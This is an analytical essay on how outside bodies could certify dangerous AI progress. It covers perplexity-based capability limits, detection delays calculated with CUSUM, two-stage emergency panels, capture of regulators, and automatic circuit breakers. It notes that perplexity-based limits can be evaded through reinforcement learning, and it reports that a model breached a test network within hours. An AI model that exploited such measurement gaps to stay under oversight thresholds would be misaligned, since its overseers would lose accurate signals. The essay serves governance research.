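In the latest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. It therefore named no certifier, although OpenAI's blueprint for American law had warned in June that self-improving AI would create problems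 existing institutions are not equipped to handle (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)).

One advantage of perplexity is that an outsider with access to a model could measure it on an agreed set of texts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures and published his company's own figures in reply. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that the score does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable while staying within the limit.

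### A trigger for doubled progress

Suppose a law pauses the largest training runs once an outside body certifies that AI progress has reached twice its earlier rate. Anthropic already uses a similar test, with weaker consequences.

Developers hold nearly all the data. Kaplan writes that developers rarely share their models' scores for predicting text. Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power, which would help show whether AI caused an acceleration. Outsiders can test public models, but those may be months behind the ones a company uses internally. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

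How long it takes to recognise a doubling depends mostly on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose the certifier gets one reading of progress a month. Call a normal month's progress 1, so that a month at the doubled rate is 2, and let *s* be the typical error in a reading (its standard deviation). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each reading carries 1/(2*s*²) units of information about which rate is the true one. Suppose also that the certifier accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 120 readings. The formula for the CUSUM test then gives

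delay ≈ ln(120) × 2*s*² ≈ 9.6 × *s*² months

| Typical error in a monthly reading | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Half a normal month's progress | 2.4 months |
| A normal month's progress | 9.6 months |
| Two normal months' progress | 38 months |

Halving the error cuts the delay to a quarter. The first row looks optimistic, because METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

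In the middle row, the certifier would need nearly ten months. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would improve about 33-fold in that time at the doubled rate, compared with about sixfold at the normal rate. The formula assumes that progress stays at double speed. If progress kept accelerating, which the trigger is meant to catch, the certifier would notice sooner but have less time left to act.

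The cost of a false alarm depends on what the certificate triggers. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on computing power for research, and a false alarm idles all of it. A 28-day pause would waste about $1.5 billion and a 180-day pause about $10 billion, before counting any lead lost to rivals. If the certifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the doubling is real and dangerous, declaring is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm worth at least nine times the cost of a false alarm, or roughly $14 billion for the short pause and $90 billion for the long one. A catastrophe could easily do more damage than that, but it is less clear whether pausing one developer would prevent it if others carried on.

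A trigger based on a single ability might be easier to certify, because the certifier would only have to measure what one model can do now. It would not need a long series of readings or an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* suggests drawing the line at work that would take a good researcher about two months without AI, such as a paper that a leading conference accepts. It also argues that independent bodies must decide when a model has crossed the line, but does not name one. However, a model could cross this line without speeding up research overall, for example if computing power were the bottleneck.

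### One panel or two stages

A single panel has to choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on better evidence. In a two-stage design, a small body that is always on call can order precautions, which lapse after a few days unless a wider body confirms them. Similarly, under India's constitution, a declared emergency lapses unless parliament approves it within a month.

To compare the designs, suppose that a single panel decides on day 30, recognises 90 percent of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of scares. Its certificate restricts the developer for 180 days. In the two-stage design, the small body decides on day 2 and also recognises 90 percent of real emergencies, but raises a false alarm in 20 percent of scares. Its order lasts until day 30, when a wider body as accurate as the single panel decides. These figures are invented, and the calculation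 assumes that the two bodies err independently.

| Design | Real emergencies with precautions from day 2 | Real emergencies certified on day 30 | Average needless restriction per scare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single panel | None | 90% | 9 days |
| Two stages | 90% | 81% | 7.4 days |
| Two stages, and the wider body can also take up cases the small body dismissed | 90% | 90% | 14.6 days |

The basic two-stage design acts four weeks sooner and restricts developers slightly less on average, because the wider body ends most false alarms early. But it certifies fewer real emergencies, because both bodies must recognise them. Letting the wider body start its own cases removes that weakness but roughly doubles the needless restriction. The extra week seems justified for a danger that might be irreversible.

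The wider body improves the decision only if it learns something new. In the example of doubled progress, 28 days would bring one more monthly reading, which would rarely settle the matter. The wider body would need to use the time for experiments, such as having some research teams work without AI and comparing their output with that of other teams. A complete halt to research would also stop the measurements, so the small body should pause the largest runs, preserve the records and let enough work continue for the wider body to study.

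The small body should not be able to repeat an expired order without new evidence, or a 28-day order could become permanent. The 28 days should also stop running while a developer withholds data, since otherwise the developer could stall until the order expired.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before reaching a finding, which suggests that provisional measures are practical. But the company was restraining itself, so the case doesn't show how a developer would react to an outsider's order.

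### Capture, rejection and fast events

Industry can easily capture a small body that deals with the same few companies every week, and governments have interests of their own. Zhang and colleagues, citing another study, note that the Chinese government is at once an investor in AI, a supplier, a customer and a regulator. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. A government with such interests might press its certifier to stay silent about a valuable company, or to find danger in a foreign one. Splitting the power to appoint the certifier's members between the government, the legislature and the courts would make this harder, but all three may want their country to lead in AI.

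Rival states may also refuse to recognise a certificate, as Russia and China did with the European notice that restored UN sanctions on Iran. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to the inner workings and training of its models. They also see little reason for the United States to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so each would have to accept the others' results. Each state would in effect be certifying its own companies, and a state that doubted a rival's certificate would have little reason to pause its own developers.

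Some events would happen too fast for any of these designs. GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours to break into the British institute's hardest test network, and a certifier that decides on day 2 would be far too late to stop a real attack at that speed. For dangers like this, a certifier would have to approve automatic stops in advance and test them in drills. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building such "circuit breakers" into AI systems. An automatic stop can misfire like any other numerical trigger, but a false alarm does little harm if people can restart the system within minutes. After a stop, the certifier would only have to decide whether the system should stay off.
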